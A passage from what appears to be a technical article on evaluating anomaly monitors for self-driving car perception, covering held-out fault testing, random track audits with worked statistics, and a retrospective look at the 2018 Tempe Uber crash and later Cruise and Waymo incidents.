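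The estimate depends on what counts as a kind. Reviewers will find more singletons if they separate jumps by weather, class and distance than if they put every jump in one group, so they should fix the categories before counting. The formula also assumes independent observations from an unchanging distribution, so the team has to start a new count after a major software update or a launch in another city.

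If the 1,000 anomalies were representative, the team could put an upper limit on the overall miss rate. Suppose the monitor misses, on average, 10% of anomalies of known kinds, which make up 96% of the total. Even if it missed all of the remaining 4%, which are of new kinds, the overall miss rate would be 0.96 × 10% + 0.04 × 100% = 13.6%.

But a log of the monitor's own alarms isn't representative, because it contains only the anomalies that the monitor flagged. The 4% is therefore the probability that the next *flagged* anomaly is of a new kind. A ghost that moves like an ordinary car never enters the log, so the estimate doesn't depend on how often such ghosts occur.

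### Practical substitutes

Each of the following methods removes part of the advantage a team has when it tests its monitor on faults it already had in mind, but none of them measures m_new.

#### Holding out whole kinds of fault

A label-free monitor doesn't train on faults, but its designers can still fit it to the faults they test it on. They choose a scoring method, a number of neighbours and a way to summarise the track, and they usually keep whatever performs best in the test. If every test fault is a speed jump, the finished monitor will be better at detecting speed jumps than other faults.

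To reduce this effect, the team can design the monitor using some kinds of fault and keep the others for a final test. With six kinds, the team could repeat the whole design process six times, leaving out a different kind each time. The gap between the scores on familiar and held-out kinds shows how much the design depends on knowing the fault in advance.

The kinds of failure held out for the final test have to be substantially different from those used to design the monitor. Holding out position jumps proves little if the designers have already used speed jumps, because the two are so similar. Swapped identities and slow drifts are better choices. The final test also works only once, because if the designers see that the monitor misses drifts and then improve it, drifts are no longer an unforeseen failure.

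#### A separate team

Designers who choose the held-out faults themselves can only include faults they have thought of. A separate team can choose them instead, using repair records, incident reports and knowledge of how each sensor fails, ideally after the designers have frozen the monitor and its threshold. The team should tell the designers the results but keep some of the faults secret for testing the next version. People in the same company may overlook the same faults, so an outside laboratory or a sensor supplier would probably find more of the ones the designers missed.

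Some faults are too dangerous or impractical to stage on a road, so Bogdoll creates unusual scenes in a simulator. A team can then test events such as an object falling from a lorry, though the simulated sensors may not fail the way real ones do.

#### Auditing random tracks

Testing a monitor on more kinds of fault makes the test broader, but it doesn't show how often the monitor fails on the road. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, describe the same problem in whole-vehicle testing. Tests that target difficult scenarios are meant to find faults, but even after thousands of them, the remaining risk is unknown. To estimate it, testers need situations drawn at random from real operation, or at least need to know how often each tested situation occurs. The paper cites an older study of large IBM software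 systems in which more than 60% of the bugs would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years, so fixing many of them would barely change the failure rate.

For a monitor, the equivalent is to check a random sample of tracks that raised no alarm. Suppose a fleet records a million tracks. The monitor flags 10,000 of them, and reviewers find that 230 are real anomalies. They also check 5,000 random tracks from the 990,000 that the monitor didn't flag, and find four anomalies. The estimates are then

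missed anomalies ≈ 4/5,000 × 990,000 ≈ 790

share caught ≈ 230 / (230 + 790) ≈ 23%

Because the sample contains only four anomalies, the 95% range for the share caught is wide, roughly 10% to 52%, and it does not account for reviewer errors. At 30 s per track, the audit takes about 42 hours of work. Checking four times as many tracks would roughly halve the width of the range.

As with alarms, the reviewers need the camera and lidar recordings. They should also check random moments of driving to find road users who never received a track. Anomalies found in random audits can go into the Good-Turing estimate without the bias of the alarm log, although finding enough of them takes a long time.

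#### Replaying real failures

The closest test of how a monitor handles unforeseen failures is a real failure that surprised the system's developers. Engineers can run the monitor on recordings from before the failure and check whether and when it would have raised an alarm. For a fair test, they have to train the monitor only on data from before the event and fix its threshold in advance. They should also report how many false alarms the same settings produce in ordinary driving, because a monitor that flags everything would pass every replay.

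Once designers know about a failure, they can no longer use it to test how a monitor handles unforeseen ones. Bogdoll notes that detected anomalies stop being anomalies once they are added to the training data. Similarly, a replay case no longer represents an unforeseen failure after a team has adjusted its monitor to pass it.

### Three road failures

The following analysis applies the checks from earlier sections to public accounts of three failures. It isn't a test result, because no monitor was run on the cars' recordings, and it benefits from hindsight.

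#### Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's radar had detected her 5.6 s before the impact. The software then reclassified her several times, switching between vehicle, bicycle and "other". After each change, it predicted her path without using her earlier positions, and it treated any object classed as "other" as stationary. It detected the danger only 1.2 s before the impact, and then delayed its response for another second because Uber had programmed it to do so to avoid braking for false alarms.

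A check for changes of class, like the one by Chen and colleagues, would have reacted first. If it tolerated one change and flagged the second, it would have raised an alarm about 4 s before the impact. At about 70 km/h, the car would have needed about 32 m to stop if it braked at 6 m/s². It covered that distance in 1.6 s, so it had to start braking at least that long before the expected impact. The alarm would therefore have left enough time to stop, but it could have prevented the impact only if it was connected to the brakes and if class changes were rare enough in ordinary traffic for the team to trust it.

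Detecting her movement required the history that the software ignored. At a walking speed of 1.3 m/s, she moved only 0.65 m in half a second, which is hard to distinguish from a typical position error. Over 4 s she moved more than 5 m, far too much for a stationary object. A monitor that kept its own record of her positions could have detected this.

The JEPA-based monitor needs eight samples from a single track to produce a result. At two samples per second, its first result would have come about 2.1 s before the impact, just early enough for the car to stop. If the tracker had started a new track at every change of class, the monitor might never have collected eight samples.

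#### The articulated bus, 2023

On 23 March 2023, a driverless Cruise car ran into the back of an articulated city bus in San Francisco at about 16 km/h. Nobody was hurt, and Cruise recalled the software in 300 cars. According to the company, the car had recognised both sections of the bus, but the rear section then hid the front one. The car reacted to the predicted path of the hidden front section instead of to the rear section directly ahead, and it braked too late when the bus slowed.

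A monitor that checks only the object list may have found nothing wrong, because a smoothly moving bus produces an ordinary track. Comparing the forecast with new measurements of the rear section would have been more useful. If the bus braked at 2 m/s² while the car's forecast had it continuing at constant speed, the rear would have been 1 m behind the forecast after one second and 4 m behind after two. With the measurement errors from the earlier normalized innovation squared example, the difference would exceed the 99% limit after about 1.2 s. Whether that was early enough depends on the distance to the bus.

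#### The towed pickup, 2023–2024

In December 2023, two Waymo cars in Phoenix hit a pickup that a truck was towing backwards at an angle, which led to the 2024 recall. A check that compares heading with direction of motion would have flagged the pickup after two samples. A monitor trained on ordinary tracks might have flagged it after eight samples, if few vehicles in its training data moved that way. Comparing the camera with the lidar would probably not have helped, because both could have measured the pickup accurately.

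The second collision happened minutes after the first. A monitor that only saves unusual tracks for later study would have recorded the pickup in the first collision, but no reviewer would have seen the recording in time to warn the second car.

| Check | Tempe | Articulated bus | Towed pickup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes of class | About 4 s before impact | No alarm | No alarm |
| Heading against motion | Unlikely | No alarm | After two samples |
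| Learned track embedding | About 2 s before impact at best | Unlikely | Possibly after eight samples |
| Forecast against new measurements | Once her movement exceeded the noise | About 1 s after the bus began to brake | Once the pickup left its predicted path |

Only the last check could have reacted in all three cases, because each car had wrongly predicted another road user's movement. That check needs the planning software's forecasts, which the object list doesn't contain, and it would raise many false alarms in ordinary traffic.

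In May 2025, Waymo recalled the software of about 1,200 cars because the cars could drive into gates, chains and similar barriers. A chain across a driveway isn't a road user, so it may have no track, and the four checks in the table would then have nothing to examine. A separate estimate of where solid objects are could help, although a thin chain reflects few laser pulses and might be missing from that estimate too.
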